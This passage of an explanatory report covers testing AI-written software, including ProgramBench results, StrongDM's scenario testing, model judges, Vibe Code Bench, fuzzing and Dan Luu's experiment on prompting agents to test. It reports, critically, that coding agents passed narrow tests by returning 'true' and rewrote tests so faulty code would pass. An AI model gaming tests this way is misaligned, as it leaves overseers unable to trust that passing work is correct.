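In the original paper, none of the nine models solved any task. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on six tasks (3%). Less than a week later, by 11 May, GPT 5.5 had solved the same task at each of its two highest settings for reasoning effort. *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* (Lieret, 2026) reports that one solution was in C and the other in Python, so comparing their source code would have shown little in common.

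Vals AI's *ProgramBench* (2026) gives more recent results for the same 200 tasks, with the same agent software and time limits. The table shows its 19 November figures next to the May result for Opus 4.7.

| Model | Tasks with every test passed | Tasks with at least 95% passed | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (May) | 0 | 6 | 51.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 38 | 127 | 87.8% |
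| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 130 | 87.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 100 | 85.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6 | 92 | 85.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 5 | 82 | 83.7% |

Fable 5.2 passed every test on 38 of 200 tasks, which is the 19.0% that Vals AI lists for it. By the looser 95% standard, its share is 63.5%, slightly behind Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Astra passes nearly as many tests on average as Fable 5.2 but solves fewer than a third as many tasks, so the leading models differ mainly in whether they get the last few details right. Astra costs about $12 and takes about 27 minutes per task, compared with $47 and two hours for Fable 5.2.

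A difference of one task means little. Vals AI reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved one task, whereas the original paper reported none. GPT 5.4 solved one task at its "high" setting and none at the higher-effort "xhigh" setting.

Models may also have memorised some of the programs. All 200 are public, and ProgramBench accepts that the models certainly saw them in training. The team tried to rule out memorisation by making models use a different language from the original's. The two Claude Opus models did worse, all three GPT models improved by 4.2 points, and the rest hardly changed. This suggests that the scores in May didn't come mainly from recalling the exact code. The website also gave near-zero scores as a reason not to worry, but scores are no longer close to zero.

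Memorisation makes a score a worse guide to how well a model will do on new work. A model that has seen SQLite's source code thousands of times may do well at rebuilding SQLite and less well at writing shop software that nobody has built before. Memorisation doesn't make the verdict on the rebuilt SQLite wrong, though, since remembered code that passes every test is as good as any other code that does.

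### What the rebuilt programs look like inside

Behavioural tests don't constrain how a model organises its code. Yang and colleagues compared the original code with the solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests. The median solution had 1,173 lines in three files, compared with 3,068 lines in fifteen files for the median original. Four models that the team examined more closely wrote 10% to 29% as many functions as the originals had, and their functions were longer, by 62% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

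Some of the difference in length could come from missing features, because solutions could fail a quarter of their tests and still be included in this comparison. A maintainer might prefer 1,173 lines to 3,068, but might dislike that most of them are in one file. The comparison used models from May, so the figures may not describe current ones.

### Tests that no solver could anticipate

*Is ProgramBench Impossible?* raises a more serious objection than the one about thresholds. The agent that writes the tests can read the source code, so it can test behaviour that the solver has no reasonable way to discover. The post's extreme case is a program with a backdoor, which behaves normally until someone enters a secret string. The solver has six hours. If the string were eight lower-case letters, trying all of the about 209 billion possibilities at a thousand per second would take more than six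 years.

The post *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* also gives a real example from seqtk, a toolkit for biological sequences that is one of the 200 programs. It reports that the hidden tests use two seqtk commands that the solver's documentation doesn't mention, one for finding runs of a repeated letter and one for counting short sequences. It says the agent writing the tests knew these commands were undocumented.

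Yang and colleagues anticipated the objection and reply that nothing is hidden in principle, because a solver can run any command that a test runs and see the same result. They add that well-maintained programs list their options in their help text. They audited all 200 tasks and found no test that used an undocumented option or command. They accept that some tests may target edge cases that are hard to think of, but consider this part of the challenge, because a good developer also has to think of boundary conditions.

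The argument from principle is weak. Being able to run any command doesn't help someone who doesn't know the command exists. The audit is a much better reply, but it conflicts with the seqtk example. Either the program reveals those two commands somewhere that the post's author overlooked, or the audit missed them. If it missed them, its count of zero is less trustworthy for the other 199 programs too.

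Even so, one model has now solved 38 tasks, which contradicts the title's suggestion that the benchmark is impossible. An undiscoverable test makes only its own task unsolvable. In an interview with Snorkel AI, John Yang recalled that people had also called SWE-bench impossible when it came out. That is a good reason to be wary of pessimism about AI, but it doesn't show whether a particular test is fair.

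A copy might also fail a test because of a detail that hardly anyone cares about, such as the last decimal place of a calculation. The audit found five programs where this could plausibly happen, including a calculator and a molecular simulator, but no tests that depended on it. The team would not have wanted to remove such tests by judgement anyway, because the eighth decimal place might matter for some uses, such as calculating a satellite's path.

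Unreliable tests are another possible source of unfair failures. ProgramBench states that every original program passes its own test suite. But according to the notes for a version of the benchmark built for Harbor, a framework for running agents, the originals will probably average slightly below 100%, partly because some tests give different results on different runs. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the Harbor version introduced the problem, and the notes attribute it to the original tests. When a program must pass every test, even slight unreliability matters. If each of 770 tests independently failed in error once in a thousand runs, the original program would fail its own suite more than half the time.

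One complaint about unreliable tests seems mistaken, though. A LessWrong commenter noticed that about 10% of one program's tests were labelled as ones the original program fails. The team's filter caught these tests and the benchmark ignores them, so they can't count against a solver.

### MirrorCode and the C compiler

MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, also has agents rebuild existing programs, but its creators were more selective. According to Yang and colleagues, the creators vetted four programs by hand, looking for ones that a human engineer could feasibly rebuild under similar constraints. They wanted the documentation and behaviour to work as a specification, so that the task would not be a reverse-engineering puzzle. This should prevent most problems like the one with seqtk, but the selection relies on somebody's judgement of what is feasible, and four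 programs are a small sample.

Epoch AI presented its preliminary results as evidence that AI could already do some coding tasks that take weeks. Around the same time, ProgramBench reported that no model could solve any of its tasks. Both took their expected answers from existing programs, so much of the contrast probably comes from which programs they chose and how strictly they scored the models.

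Anthropic's C compiler project, from February 2026, used another kind of check. Nicholas Carlini had a team of Claude agents work in parallel to write a compiler, a program that translates source code (here, C) into instructions a computer can execute. One way to check such a compiler is to compile the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, and see whether the result runs. John Yang told Snorkel AI that the project was a meaningful inspiration for ProgramBench. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* recommends checking programs through use more widely. Instead of generating tests to fill every gap, evaluators could check whether other software that depends on the rebuilt program still works. The post's reasoning is that errors tend to spread, so this might reveal more than direct tests do.

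Such a check is attractive because it needs no list of expected outputs and resembles what people want a compiler for. But the kernel doesn't use every feature of C, and a system that starts up has run only part of its own code. If it doesn't start, the fault could be almost anywhere in the compiler. The shop could run a similar check by loading its invoices into its accountant's software. A failed import would show that something was wrong with the invoices, but a successful one would show only that the software could read them. The import could succeed even if every €100 order was invoiced at €110.

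## Testing whole user flows

Buying something from the shop checks what it charges more directly than loading its invoices into other software. A user-flow test automates the purchase and checks the result, but it takes more preparation than a test of one function because it needs a running shop, a customer, a product and a payment method.

### Signing up, buying and getting a refund

Suppose the owner wants to know whether a customer can open an account, buy a €200 lamp and return it. A script can test this in five steps:

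1. It starts a fresh copy of the shop with one lamp in stock, no customers and a payment service in test mode.
2. It opens a browser, signs up with a new email address, buys the lamp with a test card and presses the refund button. Willison recommends Playwright for this, an open-source library from Microsoft that can control any of the popular browsers.
3. After each action, it waits for a sign that the shop has finished, such as an order number on the page. A fixed two-second pause would be simpler, but it would be too short on a slow day and waste time on a fast one.
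4. It checks what the customer sees and what the shop stored. The page should show a refund of €180, because the order earned the 10% discount. The payment service should have a record of the same refund, and the database should list the lamp as back in stock.
5. It throws the copy of the shop away, so that the next test starts from a known state.

The stored records matter because a page can announce a refund when no money has moved.

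A flow like this can expose faults that lie between components. Say each order record holds both the list price (€200) and the amount paid (€180), and the refund code uses the list price by mistake. The checkout passes its unit tests because it correctly charges €180. The refund code also passes if its tests use a made-up €50 order with no discount. But when a discounted order reaches the refund code, the shop pays back €200 for a lamp that cost €180. A unit test of the refund code could catch this, but only if its author knew that the checkout can charge less than the list price.

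More unit tests don't necessarily help. Paul Stack reported that Swamp, where agents write all the code, had more than 12,000 passing unit tests, but bugs still appeared at release. His account is second-hand, from *Who Owns the Test Oracle?* (2026), a post credited to the AI model Claude, and doesn't show how many of those bugs a flow test would have found.

### StrongDM's scenarios and service copies

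StrongDM, the security company whose rules forbid human code review, relies almost entirely on testing user flows to judge its software. StrongDM's *Techniques* compares code to the weights of an AI model, which people can't read and so judge by what the model does.

The company reached this position after trying ordinary tests. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, recalls that agents passed narrow tests by writing code that simply returned "true". An agent can also rewrite a test stored with the code. The team therefore wrote scenarios, which describe what a user does from start to finish, and often kept them outside the codebase, away from the coding agents. According to StrongDM's *The Principles*, the agents keep working until these scenarios "pass (and stay passing)".

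The team's software managed people's permissions across several online services. A scenario might involve a new employee who needs a finance spreadsheet, and end by checking that the employee can open it and that someone in another department can't. Running thousands of these scenarios against the real Google or Slack would exceed usage limits, cost money and look like an attack.

StrongDM's AI team built working copies of six services: Okta (which handles logins), Jira, Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) describes the method. The team gave a coding agent a service's full public documentation for programmers and had it build an imitation, then add a simplified set of screens. Jay Taylor, who created the copies, aimed to make them work with the services' popular client libraries, which are ready-made code that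 other programs use to communicate with a service. If Slack's library works unchanged with the copy, the copy resembles Slack in at least that respect.

StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* adds that the team compared each copy with the live service until it found no more differences. This is differential testing with the live service as the reference program, though the live service can change afterwards. *How to Build Your Own Software Factory*, a May follow-up by a team member, sets a lower standard. It recommends stand-ins that fake "just enough of the external behaviour to matter". This saves work, but someone has to know in advance which behaviour matters.

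Copies can also fail on demand. In the slides for Vaccari (2026), *A Harness for Behaviour*, a simulated payment service responds according to the customer's name. Jane OK's payments always succeed, John KO's are always refused, Jack ERR gets a network error and Joe HANG waits forever. A tester would struggle to get these responses from a real bank. Such copies are now a commercial product. Vizard (2026), in *LocalStack Acquires WonderTwin AI to Gain SaaS App Emulation Platform*, reported in September that one software company had bought another for its emulator of online services.

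### What a satisfaction score leaves open

Much of StrongDM's software itself contains AI agents, so the same scenario can end differently each time it runs. The team therefore replaced "all tests pass" with a score it calls satisfaction, which is the share of observed runs across all scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. A language model can judge the runs.

An average like this can hide serious faults. Suppose the team runs 500 scenarios 20 times each, and 9,900 of the 10,000 runs satisfy the judge, for a score of 99%. The other 100 could be occasional failures spread across many scenarios, or five scenarios that fail every time. If one of those five is removing a dismissed employee's access, the product isn't fit to sell. A score for each scenario would show which ones always fail.

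The company has published little evidence that the method works. McCarthy writes that the team can run thousands of scenarios an hour, but doesn't report satisfaction scores, the number of faults customers found, how often the judge is wrong, or any comparison with reviewed code. The May follow-up gives useful advice, such as requiring a run that fails before a repair and one that passes after it, but no results. A post on StrongDM's company blog describes validation as replacing code review, also without figures. Willison visited in October 2025, three months after the team of three had started, and saw working demonstrations of the copies and of simulated users going through scenarios. The demonstrations show that a small team built a working system quickly, but they don't show how many faults it misses.

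Stanford Law School's essay objects that the judge and the coding agents are the same kind of technology and may share blind spots. People could partly test this objection by judging a sample of the same runs and publishing how often they disagreed with the model judge.

Cost is another obstacle. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI use has room for improvement. Willison puts that at about $20,000 a month and finds the approach far less interesting at that price.

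### When a language model drives or judges

An ordinary test script that looks for a button called "Refund" fails if the shop calls it "Return item". A language model can read the page and press the right button. This ability is useful for judging AI-written software, because two agents given the same request rarely produce the same pages.

The same tolerance can let faults through. A model might accept any refund message as success and miss an incorrect amount of €200. It might also take a different route on each run, or fail on a page that a person could use. It seems sensible to let the model find the button and let ordinary code compare the amounts.

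*WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng et al., 2025) measured how well models judge web applications. It used 654 pairs of applications, each pair built by two models from the same request. Experts chose the better application in each pair or declared a tie. The best model judge, GPT-4.1, saw the code and screenshots of both applications and agreed with the experts 70.3% of the time. People making the same comparison agreed 84.6% of the time. Always choosing the second application would have matched the experts 42% of the time.

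Li and colleagues also tested an agent that operated the applications, which should have given it an advantage. It agreed with the experts only 60.6% of the time. However, it scored each application separately, and the best ordinary model reached only 63.9% when it did the same. In a fair comparison, the agent therefore did about three points worse, not ten.

Models that judged by reading the code too often concluded that a feature worked when it didn't. The agent too often reported that a working feature was broken, because it couldn't operate the page. Judges also failed to recognise that two designs did the same job, for example when a title was worded differently. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may well do better.

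Some of the disagreement arose because the question was vague. When two experts were asked only to choose the better application, they agreed 65% of the time. With a checklist of yes-or-no criteria, they agreed 92% of the time. Extra guidance helped the models only slightly when they compared pairs of applications.

Judging a specific outcome may be easier than judging overall quality. In *WebMMU* (2025), a model rated web pages built from mock-ups, and its ratings for layout, spacing and alignment correlated only moderately with people's (0.33 to 0.48, where 1 is a perfect match). For edits to existing web code, experts endorsed 91% of the model's verdicts, though that figure would be inflated if they saw the verdicts before making up their minds. Still, checking whether a refund arrived is more like judging a code edit than rating a page's design.

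### Scoring whole applications on Vibe Code Bench

*Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) scores AI-built web applications entirely by user flows. A model gets a short description of an app, such as one for reserving parking or approving purchases, written in the language of a non-technical customer. It has up to five hours to build the app. The benchmark has 100 descriptions, half of them held back for the final test. Twenty-eight of the apps must send email, take payments through a test version of Stripe, or both.

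GPT-5 drafted the descriptions and flows. Two product managers edited them and checked that each description contained or clearly implied everything the flows would test, which should prevent complaints like the one about ProgramBench's undocumented commands. The 964 flows have 10,131 steps in total, about ten each.

To score an application, the evaluation software starts it and opens a fresh browser for each flow. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 follows the written steps and marks each one as passed or failed. Each flow uses its own accounts and data, so one flow can't affect another. A flow passes if at least 90% of its steps do. An application that doesn't start fails every flow.

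In March 2026 the best of 16 models, GPT-5.3-Codex, passed 61.8% of an application's flows on average. Each application took it about 76 minutes and cost about $12. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 57.6% and GPT-5.2 passed 53.5%. The standard errors are four to five points, so the order of the top models is uncertain. Stronger models have since replaced all three, so the scores are an outdated measure of what AI can build.

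The benchmark separated models that other tests had placed close together. Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 were 2.8 points apart on SWE-bench, which tests repairs to existing projects, and 42.7 points apart here. Models that used the browser more to test their own work also scored higher, with a correlation of 0.72. That doesn't prove self-testing caused the higher scores, because better models may test more.

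Under the 90% rule, a ten-step flow can pass with one failed step, even if that step checks the refund amount. Tran and colleagues chose the threshold to tolerate minor errors, but counting steps doesn't distinguish minor errors from major ones. The reviewers also revised any step that a tester couldn't carry out in a browser, so a wrong amount in the database affects the result only if some page displays it.

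The choice of evaluator matters even more. Tran and colleagues found that some pairs of evaluators agreed on 93.6% of steps and others on as few as 31.8%. Two evaluators choosing pass or fail at random would agree about half the time, so in the pair that agreed least, one was probably failing most of what the other passed. Evaluator errors can also lower a score directly, because a flow counts as failed if the agent runs out of time.

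### Tests as data

People can avoid some of these problems by writing down exactly what they expect, but they also have to be able to read it. In interviews for *Tests as data* (Vaccari, 2026), 26 developers at an organisation that relied heavily on coding agents all said they did not trust their tests much. Even when developers had reviewed a test at the start, agents later rewrote it together with the code.

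In *Transcript Testing*, Lamb (2026) describes a proposed change to Apache DataFusion, an open-source database engine, that included four test functions totalling about 400 lines. Lamb suspects that reviewers often skim or skip such long tests, and admits to doing so occasionally.

Vaccari's proposal of November 2026 starts from the idea that developers become customers when AI writes the code. Their main agreement with the AI should therefore be customer tests, which describe results that a customer cares about. Vaccari would keep these tests as data, usually tables in text files, instead of code. An agent drafts the first rows and writes a program that runs each row as a test. A person then corrects and extends the table.

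For the shop's refunds, the table might look like this:

| Order | Charged | Returned | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| One €50 lamp | €50 | The lamp | €50 |
| One €200 lamp | €180 | The lamp | €180 |
| Two €60 lamps | €108 | One lamp | €54 or €48? |

The owner can read this table without knowing any programming. The owner does need to decide the refund in the last row. It could be €54, which is half of the €108 paid, or €48, if the remaining lamp is charged at its full price of €60 because it would not have earned a discount by itself. If an agent later changes the €180 refund to €200 to make a faulty program pass, the change should be easy to notice, because it is a single number in a file that should seldom change.

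A readable table can still be wrong. Vaccari's slides include a table of stock reorders, with the rule written above it. When an order takes stock below a safe level, the shop should reorder enough to bring it up to twice that level. With nine items left and a safe level of ten, the shop should reorder 11, but the table lists 20, which would bring stock to 29. Either the rule or the table needs correcting. The advantage of the format is that anyone can find the mistake by doing the sum, but someone who approves the table at a glance will miss it.

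Not every table tests a whole flow. In another of Vaccari's examples, the test opens a page listing recent changes, checks the rows, clicks "Sort by Action" and checks the new order. It runs quickly because it uses a simulated browser and prepared responses instead of a real server. But a refund test built the same way would miss the €200 refund, because the code that calculates it would never run. Vaccari bases the proposal on experience and worked examples, and has not measured whether teams that use tables release fewer faults.

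### Unreliable tests, slow runs and 1,024 paths

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Flow tests are prone to this because each one depends on many things working together, including the browser, the network and the timing of every page. If each step of a 30-step flow works 99.9% of the time, the test fails about 3% of the time even when the software has no bugs. A suite of 200 such tests would pass in full only about once in 400 runs.

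The common remedy is to repeat a failed test and accept it if it passes the second time. If failures are independent, this cuts the 3% to about 0.1%. But it hides real faults that are intermittent. If the shop loses one order in ten, a test with one retry will pass 99% of the time.

Vaccari recommends removing the causes instead. A test can skip the web page and send requests straight to the server, and it can use a local simulator in place of a remote service. Each of these changes makes the test more reliable but less like what a customer does, so it makes sense to keep at least a few flows that use the real page and the payment company's own test service.

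Willison notes that browser tests also have a bad reputation because a tiny change to a page's structure can break many of them at once. This is much less of a burden when coding agents update the tests. But an agent may change a test that had found a real fault so that it passes, which is another reason to keep the expected amounts in a table that people check.

Checking code can take more AI usage than writing it. Cindy Sridharan, whom Fowler (2026) quotes in *Recent Changes*, spends 70% of each day's AI usage on verifying patches and 20% to 30% on creating them. Flow tests add to that usage when a model has to look at every page.

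Testing every flow soon becomes impractical because each added choice multiplies the number of flows. If a customer makes five choices with four options each, such as country, delivery method, payment method, type of account and size of order, there are 4^5, or 1,024, possible flows. At two minutes each, testing them all takes about 34 hours on one machine. A sixth choice with four options raises the total to 4,096 flows and nearly six days. The real number is higher still, because customers can also press the back button or request the same refund twice.

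Testers can reduce the number of paths by covering every pair of options instead of every combination. For five choices with four options each, 16 well-chosen paths cover every pair, such as each country with each payment method. They would reveal the wrong refund if it affected every large order paid by card. If a fault needed three particular options together, there would be only a one-in-four chance that any of the 16 paths included all three.

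Even small tables can leave out combinations. One in Vaccari's slides sets shipping prices for two types of customer, two order sizes, and orders with or without an oversized item, but it lists only five of the eight combinations. It doesn't give the price for a standard customer ordering an oversized item, such as a sofa.

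## Fuzzing edge cases

People who pick test cases by hand forget some, like the price of delivering that sofa. Fuzzing lets a computer pick them instead. The tool that does this, a fuzzer, repeats a loop:

1. Generate an input, either from scratch or by altering an earlier one.
2. Run the program on it.
3. Check the result against an oracle, which may be no more than "it didn't crash or hang".
4. Keep the input for further alteration if it made the program do something new. The simplest fuzzers skip this step.
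5. If the program failed, save the input and reduce it to the smallest version that still fails.

Barton Miller and two colleagues published the original form of fuzzing in 1990. They fed random characters to Unix utilities and counted only crashes and hangs as failures. Later variants mostly improve on this by generating better inputs or using a stronger oracle (the check that decides whether a run failed).

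### A fault at runs of ten

Run-length encoding shortens text by replacing each run of identical letters with a count and the letter, so `aaab` becomes `3a1b`. Suppose an agent writes an encoder that stores only the last digit of each count. It works for runs of up to nine letters, but ten a's become `0a`, which decodes to nothing, and twelve become `2a`.

A round-trip rule catches this, since decoding must return the original. In property-based testing, the tester states such a rule and a tool searches for a counterexample. With Hypothesis, a popular tool for Python, the test is short:

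```python
@given(texts())
def test_round_trip(text):
    assert decode(encode(text)) == text
```

The difficult part is `texts()`, the generator that supplies the inputs. An obvious choice, strings of 100 random letters from an alphabet of 26, would almost never produce a run of ten identical letters. For a run to start at a given place, each of the next nine letters must match the one before, which has a probability of 1 in 26^9, or about 1 in 5.4 trillion. The run could start at any of 91 places, so, allowing for overlaps, the probability that a string contains one is about 1.6 in 100 billion.

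If each test exposes a fault with probability p, and the tests are independent, then all n tests miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one finds it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

For the random strings, a million tests have about a 1 in 62,000 chance of hitting the edge case. An even chance would take about 43 billion tests, or 50 days at 10,000 per second.

A better generator builds the text from five runs, each with a random length from 1 to 20, and gives neighbouring runs different letters so that they don't merge. Each run has an 11 in 20 chance of being ten or longer, so the probability that all five are shorter than ten is 0.45^5, or about 2%. One test finds the fault 98% of the time, and two tests find it 99.97% of the time.

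All of this improvement comes from the tester guessing that long runs might matter. If the tester had capped the runs at nine letters, p would be zero and no number of tests would help. Testers rarely know p for real software, which is one reason a fuzzing session without failures is weaker evidence than it seems.

The first text to fail might have three c's, fourteen k's, seven b's, an x and eleven m's. Hypothesis then shrinks it by deleting a piece or simplifying a letter, rerunning the test, and keeping the change only if the test still fails. It can drop everything except the k's, cut those to ten and turn them into a's. A string of nine a's passes, so it stops at ten. The programmer gets `aaaaaaaaaa`, which points to the cause much more clearly than the original 36 letters.

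### Using coverage to choose inputs

Coverage-guided fuzzers look for useful inputs without anyone specifying what matters. They start with a few sample inputs and alter them at random, by flipping bits or inserting and deleting blocks. A special compiler adds code to the program to record which branches each input reaches. If an altered input reaches a new branch, the fuzzer keeps it and alters it further.

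This lets a fuzzer make progress in small steps. Bzip2-compressed files start with `BZh`, which three random bytes match about once in 17 million tries. But if the program checks one letter at a time, a fuzzer can keep an input that gets the first letter right and continue from there, so it needs only a few hundred tries for each letter.

Coverage doesn't help much with the encoder, because the code has no separate branch for runs of ten. A fuzzer that records only which branches ran gives a string with nine identical letters no higher priority than one with three.

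Random fuzzing also works poorly when the input has to follow strict rules. A compiler immediately rejects most randomly changed programs, so its later stages go untested. Structured generators avoid this by building valid inputs. Csmith, for example, generates random C programs that avoid constructs whose meaning C leaves undefined, and people have used it to find bugs in C compilers.

The two methods can be combined. The generator bases its choices, such as how many functions to write, on a list of random bytes. The fuzzer alters the bytes, and the generator turns them into another valid program. But changing an early byte can change nearly every choice after it, so the fuzzer loses the benefit of making small changes to the program.

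### Comparing two runs

A fuzzer can also use another program as its oracle, as ProgramBench does. If an older encoder and decoder handle long runs correctly, the tester can give both versions the same texts and compare the results. This still finds the fault only if the generator produces a text containing a run of ten.

Metamorphic testing instead compares one program's results on related inputs. Doubling every letter in a text should double every count in its encoding. A run of six a's gives `6a`, so the doubled text should give `12a`, but the faulty encoder produces `2a`. This check can reveal the fault with a run of only five identical letters in the original text. About one in 5,000 random 100-letter strings contains such a run, so even the poor generator would soon find the fault.

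Other relations would miss the fault. For example, moving every letter one place along the alphabet should leave the counts unchanged, and it does so in the faulty encoder too. Testers need some idea of what could go wrong to choose a good relation.

### Simulating delays and faults

Some faults depend on when something happens rather than what the user types. Suppose the shop's payment service charges a card but its reply gets lost. If the checkout tries again, it may charge the customer twice. Testers could wait a long time for this to happen on a real network. In a simulation, they replace the network, the clock and outside services with stand-ins, and let a fuzzer choose the delays and errors.

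Wickström (2025), in *Finding Bugs in a Coding Agent with Lightweight DST*, describes a randomized test of Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent. The test generates a random series of user actions, such as sending a message or cancelling. It also simulates replies from the language model and the tools Amp calls, with some delays and errors. A fake clock skips the waiting. After the last action, the conversation must become idle, with no tool still running, and its record must obey several other rules.

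About a week's work turned up several bugs, most of them within a second of running the test. In one, Amp started running tools before the model had finished sending its requests. The tools' results ended up split across the wrong messages, and Anthropic's service then rejected everything else in that conversation. A user had already reported this problem, but such bugs are very hard to reproduce by hand. The simulation takes all its random choices from one list of bytes, so it can repeat a failure exactly.

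A simulation can include only the faults that somebody built into it. Even so, The Information's *Why AI-Written Software Needs a Flight Simulator* reported in October 2026 that executives see growing demand for simulation tools as companies build more applications with AI, though demand doesn't measure how many faults the tools find.

Mathematical proof does not seem to make this kind of testing unnecessary. Hillel Wayne, writing for Antithesis (2026), a company that sells simulation testing, argues that unit tests, property-based tests and proofs make different trade-offs, rather than each being an improvement on the last. The company has an interest in saying so, but the point seems right. A proof about a design covers every case in the design but may miss a mistake in the code, whereas a simulation runs the real code in only some of the cases.

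### Telling an agent to fuzz

In September 2026, Dan Luu tested whether agents would use these well-known techniques when told to. He had them implement the Zstandard (Zstd) compression format in Rust from the format's published specification. All the agents ran in Codex on the GPT-5.6 Sol model.

Luu tried 26 prompts. Most added a short instruction to the task, such as "Use property-based testing". One added nothing, and another said only "Make no mistakes". Four further conditions gave the agent a longer file of testing instructions, called a skill. Luu ran each condition 80 times at medium effort and 80 times at extra-high effort, and counted how many runs passed every hidden test.

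Naming a technique in the prompt rarely helped. No prompt did dramatically better than the others, and agents with no testing instructions scored above average. At extra-high effort, agents prompted about fuzzing and property-based testing did slightly better on average than those prompted about formal methods (tools for proving properties or exploring every state of a model). Results were more mixed at medium effort.

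Luu then found that most of the agents had written the ordinary tests they would have written anyway and had used the named technique superficially, if at all.

| What the prompt asked for | What happened in 160 runs |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 10 runs generated structured inputs, and half of those found real bugs |
| Differential testing | 135 compared something, but none built two full implementations |
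| QuickCheck, a property-based testing tool | 63 checked only one property |
| Test-driven development, in which tests come before code | 67 had a failing test before writing much code, compared with none without the instruction |
| TLA+, a language for modelling designs | 159 wrote a model, but Luu found none that led to a change in the code |
| Kani, a tool for checking Rust code against stated properties | 1 caught a non-trivial bug that led to a change in the code |
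| An audit after writing the code | 152 did one, and 151 reported an issue and changed the code |

The fuzzing result resembles the encoder example. Most agents sent random bytes or randomly altered valid files, and their programs kept rejecting these for failing the same few checks. The ten runs with structured inputs got past those checks. Five of the ten found bugs, which is a good rate, but the sample is very small.

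Differential testing had the third-lowest score. The agents tended to write the same routine twice in the same way, so both copies had the same bug and the comparison passed.

### What the agents proved

The formal methods mostly failed because the agents proved things that didn't matter. Verus can prove that Rust code matches a specification, but agents used it only to prove abstract facts about Zstd. Some proofs assumed that a number lay within a certain range and then concluded that it did. Agents using Lean, another proof tool, mostly proved simple arithmetic that was unlikely to be wrong.

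Other agents had solvers that can decide whether a set of logical constraints is consistent. One calculation in Zstd combines two bytes and adds the constant 0x7F00. Many agents used a bitwise "or" instead of addition. The two operations agree when the second byte is zero, so a test with a small value would pass, but they differ for most larger values. Agents proved facts related to this calculation but still wrote it incorrectly.

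An agent using the modelling tool Alloy found a counterexample in which an 8-bit number overflowed. The actual program used 64-bit numbers, so this could not happen, and the agent complicated the code unnecessarily. Agents using the theorem prover ACL2 scored higher than those with no instructions, but many of their runs exhausted 192 GiB of memory. Luu left those runs out, which makes the score hard to interpret.

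These agents hardly applied formal methods to the parts of Zstd where the bugs were, so none of this shows that formal methods are poor at finding bugs.

### Test data that reads the same backwards

One frequent bug involved the order of bits. Zstd writes some sequences of bits in one direction and reads them in the other. Many agents failed to reverse the order, then tested their code on palindromes, which read the same in both directions. Reversing 1001 changes nothing, for example, so the faulty code passes. It would fail a test on 1011, which reverses to 1101, if the test's expected answer were correct.

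Random data would nearly always have avoided this accident, because only one in 65,536 random 32-bit sequences is a palindrome. The choice of oracle also matters. If an agent's compressor and decompressor both use the wrong order, every input still passes a round-trip test. Exposing the fault then requires a file from a correct Zstd program or an expected answer worked out from the specification.

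Some agents made a similar mistake with a part of the format that stores four streams of data and a table of where each one starts. They tested it with four identical streams, so a program that confused one stream with another could still pass.

Luu wrote one of the four skills in about two minutes, partly to prevent such mistakes. Its instructions were to list the parts likely to contain subtle bugs, prefer asymmetric examples, and avoid random inputs that all end in the same error. Agents given this skill scored highest of any condition, but they still ignored much of it. One identified the bit order as a risk, worked out the answer separately and audited the code, but then tested the code on a palindrome and failed the hidden tests.

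### How far the experiment goes

Luu warns against reading much into the exact ranking of the conditions. The standard error of a pass rate over 80 runs can be as high as 5.6 percentage points, and among 30 conditions a few will do well by luck. For example, a popular skill called ECC scored almost as well as no instructions, but in 16 of its runs the agents opened the skill's file late or not at all, and all 16 passed. The runs in which agents followed the skill scored below average.

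The experiment also relies mainly on one task and one model. Test-driven development also did badly on a second task, the email protocol IMAP, but Luu discusses that only briefly. Zstd has an unusually clear specification and requires a lot of work on individual bits, so software for a shop might give different results. OpenAI has since released its GPT-6 models, which may test better.

Perhaps most importantly, each agent got one prompt and no follow-up. In Luu's experience, looking at the first attempt and typing a few more sentences often puts an agent on the right track. Earlier in the year, Luu reported in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* that fuzzers written by language models find real and often serious bugs in most projects within minutes, even though they miss basic kinds of input. Luu also finds that fuzzing usually exposes more bugs, with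 fewer false alarms, than asking a model to look for them. These are impressions from practice that the September experiment didn't test.

### Agents that write input generators

Agents do better when writing a generator is their only task. In *Fuzzing with Agents?*, Vikram (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 write generators for seven Java libraries, including a JavaScript compiler and a JSON reader. An agent could read the library's source code, try its generator in two-minute sessions and revise it for up to an hour. Each generator cost between $7.54 and $12.84 on average, depending on the version of the agent. Vikram then ran each generator for three hours and compared the number of branches it reached with the number reached by generators that people had written for earlier research.

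On six of the seven libraries, at least one of three versions of the agent reached more branches than the human-written generator, and on four the difference was statistically significant. Taking the best of three versions favours the agents, and some of the human-written generators were weak. The largest gain, 148%, was over a generator for bzip2 files that produced random bytes. A 31% gain on Rhino, which runs JavaScript, is more impressive. The agent had read Rhino's source code and generated unusual JavaScript constructs that the human-written generator left out.

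On BCEL, a library that reads compiled Java files, all three versions reached 54% fewer branches than the human-written generator, which built its files with BCEL's own construction functions. The agents could read these functions in the source code, but none used them. They wrote the files byte by byte instead, and BCEL often rejected the files early.

Two versions of the agent also received reports on which important branches their inputs rarely reached. For example, in a compiler for a simplified form of Python, 822 inputs reached one check on addition, but only 24 of them added lists holding different types of value. The reports improved the generator in 74% of runs. Final coverage was still about the same as for the version without reports, so most of the benefit came from the agent's first attempt.

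Coverage-guided mutation increased the number of branches the human generators reached by 40% on average. It made no significant difference to the number the agents' generators reached on any library, probably because those generators already produced well-structured inputs. This suggests that effort is better spent on improving the generator than on a more sophisticated fuzzer. However, Vikram measured only coverage, not the number of bugs found.

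### Agents that look for broken rules

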